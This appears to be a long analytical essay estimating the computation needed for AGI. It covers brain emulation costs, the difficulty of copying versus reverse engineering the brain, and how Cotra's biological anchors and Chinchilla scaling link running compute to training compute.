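Nearly all of this reading is wasted. A typical synapse might receive one spike per second, so in 9,999 out of 10,000 updates nothing has happened to it. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which takes roughly 100 FLOP each time. At one spike per second, each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need only 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s because their voltages change all the time, so they account for most of the total.

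Sandberg and Bostrom expected event-driven programs, which update a neuron only when a spike arrives, to save little computation. They calculated that a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets a new spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so waiting for the next spike saves nothing over updating the neuron every 0.1 milliseconds. This is right for the neuron, but it doesn't apply to a synapse that has its own changing state, because each synapse receives only one spike a second. Almost all of the computation in the 2025 scenario is for such synapses.

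The scenario also leaves out long-term learning, as do most estimates of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues write that neither of their emulations could form new memories. If researchers knew the brain's update rules, including them would roughly double both the computation and the memory. Tracking the calcium in each synapse would probably be the most demanding part. Calcium rises within about a millisecond of a spike and seems to help determine whether the synapse grows stronger. Following it closely could increase the computation fivefold.

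With learning included, the total is about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Event-driven updates would reduce this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 50. The saving is smaller than the synapse figures suggest because neurons still need constant updates, and looking up scattered synapses and sending spikes between chips take time. Storing numbers in 16 bits would roughly halve what remains. That leaves the equivalent of 3×10¹⁷ to a little over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 4,500 to 20,000 H100s.

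### Why memory sets the price

At this point, memory becomes the limit. Every synapse's state has to stay in memory even if no spike arrives for a minute. With learning included, the states take up 3 to 5 petabytes (3 to 5 million gigabytes), depending on how many of the numbers the program can store in 16 bits. An H100 holds 80 GB, so storing the states would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips.

An emulation that runs on 10,000 to 40,000 chips therefore depends on compression, especially at the lower end of the range. Ten thousand H100s hold 0.8 petabytes, which is less than 5 bytes per synapse. Recording which of 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes 37 bits, nearly all of that space. The program could save memory by discarding most of the weakest synapses. This may work, since a minority of strong synapses could have most of the influence on neural activity, but nobody has shown that a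 detailed brain simulation still behaves properly afterwards.

Renting 10,000 to 40,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour costs $20,000 to $80,000 for each hour the emulation runs at human speed. With the full 3 to 5 petabytes, the price would be $75,000 to $125,000 per hour.

Faster processors won't help much here, because memory capacity has grown more slowly than processing speed. The American supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but it has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5.4 petabytes would just about hold one human brain at this level of detail.

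All of these prices assume that the chips can exchange spikes without delaying one another, which there is some reason to doubt. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs in 2024. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. Their neurons were much simpler than five-compartment ones and averaged about 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Even so, the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed. Newer chips and better software would probably close some of this gap, but it seems optimistic to expect human speed from a similar number of chips when the neurons are more complicated and have many more synapses.

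### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A large 2025 simulation modeled a much smaller brain in much more detail. Teams led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo simulated the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) reports that the simulation had almost 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron had hundreds of compartments.

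The full simulation used all of Fugaku's nearly 159,000 computing nodes and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Arkhipov considered this impressive because even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Fugaku can perform at most 4.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so in 32 seconds it could do up to 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP. The five-compartment scenario needs the same amount to simulate one second of an entire human brain, which has roughly 9,000 times as many neurons. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because programs rarely get close to a computer's peak speed, but it gives an idea of how much more computation is needed when neurons have hundreds of compartments instead of five.

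Even a neuron model with hundreds of compartments may leave out active channels in the neuron's branches. Neulite's *Publication*, a web page for the software that ran the simulation, specifies a "perisomatic" neuron model. In the Allen Institute's models of this type, only the area around the cell body has active channels, and the branches conduct current passively. A simulation with active channels throughout the branches would need even more computation.

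The team simulated the electrical activity of a cortex at rest, using cell properties and wiring from the Allen Institute's databases. The model can't learn, and it lacks detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their inputs. Nobody has shown it doing anything a mouse does with its cortex, such as recognising an object or learning a route.

Arkhipov thinks a model of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on Fugaku at a similar level of detail. If running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of activity would take more than five hours. He also warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make the model complete or accurate.

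### Why copying the brain is wasteful

Much of the extra computation is wasted, as in Byrnes's example of a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating a pocket calculator's chip. Emulators for old computers avoid most of this waste. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that such an emulator reproduces what the processor does to the bits in its memory but doesn't simulate the electronics, which would be inefficient and add little of interest. Programmers can leave out the electronics because engineers designed the machine to work in bits and documented what each instruction does. Neuroscientists have no such documentation for the brain, so they have to include more detail in case it matters.

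Emulating a video game console accurately can take far more computation than emulating it roughly, even when there is a manual. Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator* quotes an article on programs that let a PC play games for the Super Nintendo, a console from the early 1990s. Early emulators ran on a PC with a 25 MHz processor, but an accurate one may need 3 GHz, or 120 times the clock speed. The fast emulators make small mistakes. In the opening animation of a Zelda game, one of them makes some spinning triangles finish their rotations far too soon. Most players would hardly care, because they can still play the game.

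An AGI can avoid both kinds of waste because it doesn't need to simulate neurons or match a particular brain's behaviour down to the last spike. Small errors may matter to someone who wants to preserve a specific person, but an engineer who wants a system that can do a skilled person's job can accept any differences that don't harm the work.

An emulation also copies the brain's inefficiencies. Neurons are slow and unreliable, so the brain evolved workarounds. Some of these would be pointless on a chip that can add two numbers exactly in about a nanosecond, but the emulation still has to carry them out. It also has to imitate living cells on hardware that works quite differently.

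One commenter in the forum discussion *How good an emulation is required?* doubts that the console comparison applies to brains. A rough console emulator makes only a few games unplayable, but a rough brain emulation might not work at all until it represents most of what happens at a lower level. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to build an emulation, because they may have to simulate a lot of detail. It is a weaker objection to the idea that AGI needs little compute, since today's AI systems already do much skilled intellectual work without simulating ion channels.

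A faithful emulation of a skilled adult would count as an AGI, so the computation needed to run it is an upper bound on what AGI requires. The bound is very loose. Even after all the reductions, the emulation needs 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 300 times Carlsmith's best guess and 3,000 times Byrnes's limit.

The upper bound is also only as reliable as the choice of detail behind it. If a brain emulated with five-compartment neurons turns out not to work, the computation it uses isn't an upper bound on what AGI needs. The emulation then has to be made detailed enough to work, which raises the bound. Even a correct bound applies only to what AGI needs in principle. Developers who can neither emulate a brain nor find an efficient algorithm could build a first AGI that uses more computation than an emulation would.

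## How hard is it to create AGI by reverse engineering the brain?

One way to build an AGI from the brain is to copy it by measuring how each type of neuron responds to its inputs, mapping the connections between neurons, and simulating the whole brain, without finding out why it works. The other is to reverse engineer it by working out what its parts do and writing new code that does the same. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) think copying could work. Byrnes is pessimistic about copying and more hopeful about reverse engineering.

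Both sides want a connectome, a map of every connection in a human brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes expects getting one to be the hard, slow and expensive part of uploading a person. Someone who only wants an AGI needs it less, because reverse engineering would give them the brain's learning algorithms, and the system could then learn for itself instead of inheriting a particular person's knowledge.

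### Copying without understanding

Hanson (2011) argues in *Signal Mappers Decouple* that a brain emulation has to reproduce only the few quantities that carry signals and the way each cell transforms them. He describes the brain as a signal processor, a device that has to maintain some relation between its inputs and its outputs. The physical device can vary in vastly more ways than its signals do, and it would fail if all that other variation kept disturbing the signals. He concludes that evolution must have isolated the brain's signals from most of what goes on around them.

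Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers need to understand how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels. He points out that 200,000 people already had artificial ears, which work without simulating the tissue of a real ear. People can also do most jobs after a knock on the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal.

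The writer Timothy B. Lee objected that the brain, unlike a computer, has no written specification. Modellers have to guess which details matter, and their small errors could grow as they do in a weather forecast. Hanson replied that the weather, unlike the brain, doesn't process signals, so we shouldn't expect it to isolate them. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee (2011) answered that Hanson had changed his claim, because finding the right signals already takes a fairly detailed understanding of the brain. Lee seems right. Hanson gives a good reason to think that only a few quantities matter, but not a way to find out which ones.

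davidad shortens the list with an argument about speed, which he sets out in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue that also includes Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much further than the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else must be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. It follows that membranes and synapses do all the processing, and a copy can leave out gene regulation and most of the cell's interior.

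A wiring diagram still wouldn't be enough. Proteins in the membrane turn incoming chemicals into voltages, and davidad bets that at least dozens of kinds behave differently enough to matter. The scan has to measure how densely each kind covers each part of the cell. To do this with ordinary light microscopes, he would expand the tissue elevenfold in every direction, which turns 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain and spinal cord into 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the scan takes:

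1.9 m³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ m³ per second = 1.9×10¹⁴ microscope-seconds

Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion. Faster optics might reduce the cost to about $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined them with good enough tissue preparation.

The speed argument only covers fast thinking. One reader objected that most of what we care about takes longer than five minutes, which may be long enough for synapses to change. According to the dialogue's host, davidad himself said the upload might resemble the patient H.M., who could not form new memories. Such an upload might hold a good conversation, but it couldn't learn a new job, so it would not be an AGI.

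### Simple functions with inscrutable mechanisms

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes doubts that scientists will explain everything about even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future. But he thinks an engineer can usually do without such an explanation, because a circuit can work in a hopelessly complicated way and still do something simple.

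Byrnes's main example is the rhythm-making circuit in a lobster's stomach, whose function a programmer can reproduce with one line of code. Researchers know how its neurons connect. In 1980 Allen Selverston published a much-discussed article asking whether such circuits could be understood at all, and according to the book Byrnes quotes, the situation has only become more complex since. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and its composition changes over time.

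Natural selection puts little pressure on mechanisms to be tidy. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a computer version of natural selection to arrange 37 logic gates on a chip, and the resulting circuit did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. It used the transistors as more than on/off switches, apparently relied on stray electrical coupling, and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Hanson expects selection to remove this kind of coupling from signal processors, so Thompson's circuit is some evidence against his view. However, a brain has to keep working through fevers and knocks on the head, which should favour sturdier designs than Thompson's.

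Byrnes expects a circuit's useful function to be simple even when its mechanism isn't, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps an animal do this, there should be an explanation of how, and a programmer who knows it can write code that does the same. He is most confident about the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, predicts what will happen and chooses actions that bring rewards. Anything that makes it better at this must do so for some reason, such as a more accurate prediction or a smarter search.

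Byrnes is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates innate reactions. An instinct might have evolved for no simple reason, because it helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. He thinks AGI doesn't need the complex social instincts that separate people from rats, although understanding them would help make an AGI safe.

This leads Byrnes to the strange conclusion that the principles of human intelligence will be far easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. But he sets a broader task for the worm, which is to explain every way its neurons help it survive, including tricks that are useful once in many generations. Understanding human intelligence, in his comparison, means explaining a known set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology. When a commenter objected, Byrnes agreed that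 the human brain is obviously harder to understand if the task is the same.

The lobster example also understates how hard reverse engineering usually is, because anyone can observe that the lobster's circuit produces a rhythm. It is much harder to tell what a chemical change inside a synapse is for, especially if its effect appears hours later. Studying how the brain learns is like having to infer the rules of chess from the code of Byrnes's chess program.

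### Slow processes are expensive to study

A slow process adds little to the compute needed to run a program, because the program seldom has to update it. But slow processes are more expensive to study. Someone who wants to know what a neuron does in the 20 milliseconds after a spike could in principle collect 50 trials a second from one piece of tissue, or more than 4 million a day. If the effect takes eight hours, as one of the molecular changes behind taste aversion does, the limit is three trials a day. Laboratories can study many pieces of tissue at once, but each one adds to the expense.

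Byrnes doesn't think an AGI needs taste aversion, but he suspects similar processes matter for intellectual work, because people seem to find it easier to use a concept they thought about three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday. A system without such processes might be worse at research.

The neurons that release the hormone oxytocin show how long it can take to model such processes from the bottom up. While a mother is suckling, these cells fire together every few minutes, and each burst sends a pulse of milk-releasing oxytocin into her blood. Researchers knew this behaviour well and could reach the cells unusually easily, but they still needed about twenty years to explain how the cells synchronise, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions connect them. A model published in 2008 finally reproduced the bursts. In it, the cells release oxytocin and a second chemical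 from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and both spread through the surrounding tissue.

An engineer could describe the same function in a sentence: when the young suckle, release a short pulse every few minutes. Byrnes uses this example to argue that slow chemistry is a bigger problem for copying neurons than for reverse engineering the circuit. Reverse engineers can skip the mechanism once they recognise the behaviour, but people who copy neurons have to find it, even if they don't know what behaviour it should produce.

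Metabotropic receptors make the brain especially hard to copy. Ionotropic receptors are easy to model because they just change the flow of ions into the cell immediately. Metabotropic receptors start a cascade of reactions inside the cell, which can have almost any effect over almost any length of time. The cascade might change which genes the neuron uses, how much of a signalling chemical it produces, or how its synapses learn. A faithful copy may have to include the cascades in every type of neuron that has these receptors.

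Gene expression raises a similar problem, because neurons can store information in the nucleus and permanently change their behaviour. Byrnes believes that most human learning happens in and around synapses, but he doubts that a copy could ignore the rest. Support cells called astrocytes are involved too. In the brain region that keeps the body's daily rhythm, they vary their use of certain genes over the day, which influences when an animal is active.

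If engineers know what a genetic change accomplishes, they can judge what they lose by leaving it out, and perhaps find a workaround. Without that knowledge, they have a simulation that doesn't match the data and little idea why. According to a participant in the davidad dialogue, a researcher in this position first looks for bugs in the simulator, then for faults in the scan and the original experiment, and finally has to consider that the brain uses a kind of signal nobody measured. By adjusting enough parameters, the researcher may get a bad model to fit very well.

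### What would it cost to find the update rules?

The critical uncertainty in copying a brain is its update rules, which determine how synapses change as it learns. For decades, scientists have had good equations for how a neuron behaves over milliseconds. They also have models of learning that match what synapses do under particular laboratory procedures, but nobody knows whether these models hold for the brain's natural activity. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail require dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapse for days. They can measure living cells in a dish repeatedly, but those cells may not behave as they would in a brain.

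Learning also seems more sensitive to chemistry than thinking is. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and sleep loss badly disrupts memory storage, but people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Hanson takes the effects of drugs as a sign that the brain tolerates disturbance, and he may be right if an emulation only has to work for a day. But a drug's effects wear off, while an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would keep making the same errors, which could accumulate as it learned.

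To measure the rules directly, researchers would grow human neurons of a known type for one to three months, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and record their molecular state. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100. Preserving a cell kills it, so each measurement shows the cell at only one point in time.

The alternative is to simulate the chemistry. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated how one enzyme switches on inside a single dendritic spine, the tiny outgrowth on which many synapses sit. They tracked about 1,000 molecules, and simulating 10 seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 hours on one processor core. Learning takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as those 10 seconds and involves many more reactions. A useful simulated measurement would therefore require roughly 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP and cost $20,000 to $2 million on rented GPUs. Using typical figures, that is 1,000 to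 10,000 times the cost of a measurement in real cells.

| Number of measurements | Cost in real cells | Cost by simulation | Compute for the simulations (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5 million | $200 million to $20 billion | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| 1 million | $100 million | $20 billion to $2 trillion | 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ |
| 100 million | $5 billion to $10 billion | $2 trillion to $200 trillion | 10³⁰ to 10³² |

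These are rough estimates, and nobody knows which row applies. A million measurements might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own rules regardless of context, but researchers might need 100 million or more if the rules depend heavily on what neighbouring cells are doing.

Simulation has some advantages that reduce the gap. It records every molecule's whole history, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than experiments. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute each simulation needs, while experimenters would still have to wait months for cells to mature.

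Creating AGI this way uses compute before anyone has a system to train or run. The low estimate for a million simulations, 10²⁸ FLOP, would run a brain-sized system for about 300,000 years at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reverse engineers might avoid most of this compute, because they need a learning rule that works, which may be simpler than the brain's, and they can test a candidate by checking whether it learns.

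### What worms, flies and mice have shown

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, but nobody has faithfully simulated the worm. As of 2026, BAAIWorm, the most advanced simulation of the whole animal, reproduces basic movements in a simulated body. Its synapses are fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

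Part of the explanation is that few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. davidad has worked on copying the worm and remains hopeful about copying people. Still, the worm has so few neurons that the compute needed to run an emulation of it can't be holding researchers back.

The fruit fly is an even clearer example. Several complete wiring diagrams of adult fly brains now exist, and one GPU can simulate an entire nervous system of that size. The resulting models reproduce the known activity of some circuits but aren't faithful copies of the animal. A good wiring diagram can also leave basic questions open. For more than fifty years, scientists have argued over two models of how circuits detect motion, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. In 2017 researchers published the wiring of a motion-detecting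 circuit in the fly, including which synapses excite and which inhibit, but according to the book Byrnes quotes, this didn't settle the argument.

Researchers can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they don't have a wiring diagram of its whole brain, so the cortex simulation on Fugaku could not use one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet captures single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. Datasets that cover both wiring and activity in the same animal are exceptionally rare, and the wiring data often lack the molecular details needed to build a model.

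The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

These results are good evidence that copying a brain is hard for reasons other than the compute needed to run the copy. They are weaker evidence about how hard reverse engineering is. If Byrnes is right that a worm's complete design is harder to understand than human intelligence, engineers could build an AGI before anyone understands the worm's complete design.

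### How much is there to understand?

Byrnes doubts that all the brain's circuits consist of a few types of neuron. If they did, copying the brain might be easier, because scientists could study those types and ignore the many things the circuits do. But the thalamus, for example, contains junctions between three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. There may be about as many unusual components to study as there are functions.

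He also thinks the genome limits how many functional parts the brain can have. People have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which have to build the entire body as well as the brain. He concludes that scientists would have to work out at most hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, functional parts.

Commenters on Malmesbury's *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* debate this reasoning. Some object that DNA is useless without a cell to interpret it, so the size of the genome understates the complexity of the design. One compares the genome to a seed number from which a computer game generates a whole landscape. Another replies that useful features still have to be specified, because getting a landscape with a feature that takes 100 bits to describe would require searching through about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds. Similarly, if hunger makes one specific group of neurons signal another to burn less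 energy for heat, something in the DNA has to specify that connection.

The same commenter accepts that learning is different, because a short program can build a system that later learns far more than the program contained. This doesn't weaken Byrnes's argument, because an engineer can also write a short learning program, although they would then have to pay to train it.

The genome is a good reason to expect that reverse engineering the brain can be finished, but it doesn't show that this will happen soon. Thompson's 37 gates suggest that even a short design can take a very long time to understand.

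An engineer also can't tell from the length of the genome which details of the brain matter. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. They say scientists poorly understand the importance of features such as specific proteins, direct electrical connections between cells, non-neuronal cells and neuromodulators. They are asking what a faithful emulation needs, and an AGI may need much less. But a reverse engineer who drops a detail too early could lose something that makes the whole system learn well.

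### Can anyone reverse engineer something nobody designed?

Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025), in *Modern Alchemy*, reject reverse engineering as a way to study the mind. They point out that real reverse engineers work on things that other people made, usually with help from the makers' documents. No such documents exist for the brain. Europeans took roughly four centuries to reproduce true Chinese porcelain, using experiments and spies. The Soviet Union and its allies cloned IBM's System/360 computers in only a few years, but they had licences, stolen information and a good knowledge of how computers work.

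Guest and colleagues also accuse neuroscientists of confusing two kinds of success. A copy of porcelain has to match the material's properties, while a copy of a computer only has to run the same programs. The Soviet clones of IBM's machines differed a good deal from the originals inside. Many neuroscientists say that the brain is a computer, but then judge a model by how closely its internal activity matches brain data. If a cloned computer fails a test, its builders can't necessarily tell from the failure what to fix. Guest and colleagues add that no general procedure can determine whether two computers will always behave the same way.

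Much of this is a problem for copying a brain but not for Byrnes's approach. An AGI doesn't have to behave exactly like any brain, so its builders don't need proof that it's equivalent to one. The Soviet clones even support his claim that you can reproduce a function without reproducing the mechanism.

But the Soviet engineers knew what their machine should do, because IBM's instruction set specified it. Byrnes has to work out an equivalent description for the brain. He hopes to do so by combining what is known about useful algorithms, neuroscience and psychology into a coherent account. Psychology alone is too ambiguous, because an AGI builder wants the learning algorithm, while experiments on adults mostly reveal what they have learned and experiments on infants mostly reveal what is innate. Byrnes admits that his optimism rests on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that researchers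 already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence. Many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries, though he thinks some of them mean a much more complete explanation than he does.

### Imitating behaviour instead

In a comment under *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Cannell proposes to avoid most of the neuroscience by recording what a brain does and training an artificial network to do the same. Machine learning researchers call this distillation. A system's behaviour contains indirect evidence of the computation that produced it, and training can recover part of that computation. Cannell argues that this already happens when developers train networks on pictures with human-written descriptions, because the networks partly absorb the visual abilities of the people who wrote the descriptions.

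He suggests starting with a mouse. Cameras and sensors would record a real mouse in a laboratory, and developers would train a network to control a simulated mouse in a simulated copy of the room until the two mice behaved alike. Neuroscience would help developers choose a network that learns efficiently, but wouldn't be strictly necessary.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate what imitation can miss with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. This is a serious flaw in a copy of a person but less of a problem for AGI, which doesn't need anyone's childhood memories. The system could still fail in situations unlike those in its training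 data.

Developers have mostly built current AI systems without reverse engineering the brain. The idea of a neural network came from biology, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, owed essentially nothing to neuroscience. By training networks to imitate, developers use data and compute in place of some of the understanding they lack. The trained network may also need more compute to run than a program written by someone who understood what the brain does.

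### How missing understanding becomes a running cost

Byrnes's main doubt about his low estimate of the compute needed to run AGI is that researchers might miss one of the brain's efficient principles and make up for it with scale. But the estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* allows about three years for improvements after AGI arrives, so this would make it too low only if researchers still hadn't found the principle by then.

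A simpler case shows how ignorance turns into running compute. Suppose researchers know that a chemical process inside neurons matters, but not what it accomplishes. They can simulate the chemistry in every copy of the system, which costs an extra *E* FLOP/s per copy. Or they can spend *R* FLOP on research, find a rule that does the same job almost for free, and use it in every copy from then on. If they run *n* copies for *t* seconds, the research saves compute when:

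*R* < *n* × *t* × *E*

Suppose the research takes 10²⁹ FLOP, the middle of the range for a million simulated measurements, and simulating the chemistry takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly what Bhalla's estimate implies for the whole brain. The research would then save as much compute as it used after 10¹² seconds of running time, or about 32,000 copies running for a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why a first AGI could be very inefficient while later ones are not. A developer who can run only a few copies might reasonably accept the inefficiency.

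Simulation can't replace understanding at every level of detail. Simulating the molecules in one dendritic spine for about 1,000 seconds of activity takes 10²² FLOP. Doing this in real time would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the five-compartment emulation of an entire human brain. Nobody could do that for all 10¹⁴ synapses. Researchers who don't understand the chemistry would have to find a simpler model of it, leave it out, or train a large network that makes up for its absence.

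Training a large network is closest to what Byrnes has in mind. He suspects that a scaled-up language model with some additions might pass the test in the Metaculus question about human-level AI, and that such a system could be huge. This might help explain why Metaculus forecasters expected AGI to need thousands of times more compute than he did.

Byrnes is less worried that developers will include parts they don't need. Researchers used a method called attention alongside other components for years, until "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, showed that many of those components were unnecessary. He expects somebody to remove this kind of waste within three years of the first AGI. Developers can find an unnecessary part by removing it and checking that the system still works, but they have no similar test for a principle nobody has thought of.

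## How does the cost of running a system affect the cost of training it?

Carlsmith noted that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, and Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on this link. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats her forecast and the older ones by Moravec and Kurzweil as versions of one method, which is to estimate how much compute AGI needs and then predict the year developers will have it.

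The compute needed to train a network depends on how much compute it takes to run and how much data it must train on. Most of the disagreement is about the amount of data.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on a model's effects, so a model might meet it without being an AGI as defined above. The estimates assume the methods of 2020.

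She starts with Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raises it to 10¹⁶, because she expects artificial networks to be somewhat less efficient than brains. To compare systems that work at different speeds, she counts FLOP per subjective second, the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* illustrates this with reading. People read three or four words a second, so a model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s uses as much compute per subjective second as a brain.

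Cotra then tries six "anchors", each of which takes a different biological quantity as a guide to training compute. The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, for a newborn to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, for several reasons. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 10,000 lifetimes of practice. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a network would have to learn. Human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thinks training is more like manufacturing.

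That gives 10²⁷ FLOP. She then lowers the probability of the smallest values, because some company would probably have trained a transformative model already if it took so little compute. This raises the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. By 2022, Google had trained its PaLM language model with about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure, and PaLM was not an AGI.

The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor had the brain of a tiny worm, which performs about 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

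Three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight in her forecast. They use this formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

The horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be a second or so for predicting the next word, but months for managing a project. Cotra assumes that the number of data points grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) raised to the power 0.8. She expects a model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second to have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 3×10¹³ data points:

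10¹⁶ × 32 × 3×10¹³ ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

The genome anchor uses the same formula with only 7.5×10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, and a horizon of several years. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact network. She calculates that if this anchor were right, a mouse-sized model could be trained to pick up new video games for about $2.25 million. Nobody had managed this by 2020, despite various attempts.

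| Anchor | Calculation | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Effect of a tenfold higher running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds, then adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula above, about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% | about 60 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula above, about 9 hours | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | about 60 times |
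| Neural network, long horizon | Formula above, about 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% | about 60 times |
| Genome | Formula above, with 7.5×10⁸ parameters | 3×10³³ | 10% | 10 times |
| Evolution | 10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% | none, unless the worm figure changes too |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training needs more compute than any anchor suggests. The last column ignores Cotra's correction for low values, which would reduce the effect on the lifetime anchor. In that column, the brain's FLOP/s matters much more under some anchors than under others. Under the neural-network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, a larger running estimate raises the training estimate in two ways, because each data point takes more compute to process and a larger model needs more data points.

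The horizon length matters just as much. Going from 32 seconds to a year raises the median training estimate by a factor of ten million, and neuroscientists can't determine the right horizon by measuring synapses. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her simple models, learning shifts gradually from short tasks to long ones, and the average horizon could be 15 minutes or more than four years, depending on how well skills from short tasks carry over.

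### When a tenfold error becomes a hundredfold error

We can write the lifetime anchor, without Cotra's adjustments, as a single line. If *R* is the running compute in FLOP/s, then:

training compute = *R* × 10⁹

If *R* is ten times too high, the training estimate is also ten times too high.

Language models follow a steeper rule. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 of them to find the best way to spend a fixed amount of training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of training tokens (abstract quoted in nostalgebraist, 2022). The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

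Suppose a model has *N* parameters and follows the Chinchilla rule:

1. Running it takes 2*N* FLOP per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition.
2. Training it takes about 6*N* FLOP per token. The model first processes the token, which takes 2*N*, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4*N* more.
3. It trains on 20*N* tokens, so training takes 6*N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP.
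4. If human speed means 10 tokens per second, running it takes *R* = 20*N* FLOP/s.

Since *N* = *R* / 20, we can write the training compute in terms of the running compute:

training compute = 120 × (*R* / 20)² = 0.3 × *R*²

Under this rule, a tenfold error in *R* becomes a hundredfold error in training compute. The next table applies both rules to several estimates of the brain's FLOP/s, assuming that a model with the same running compute as the brain would be equally capable.

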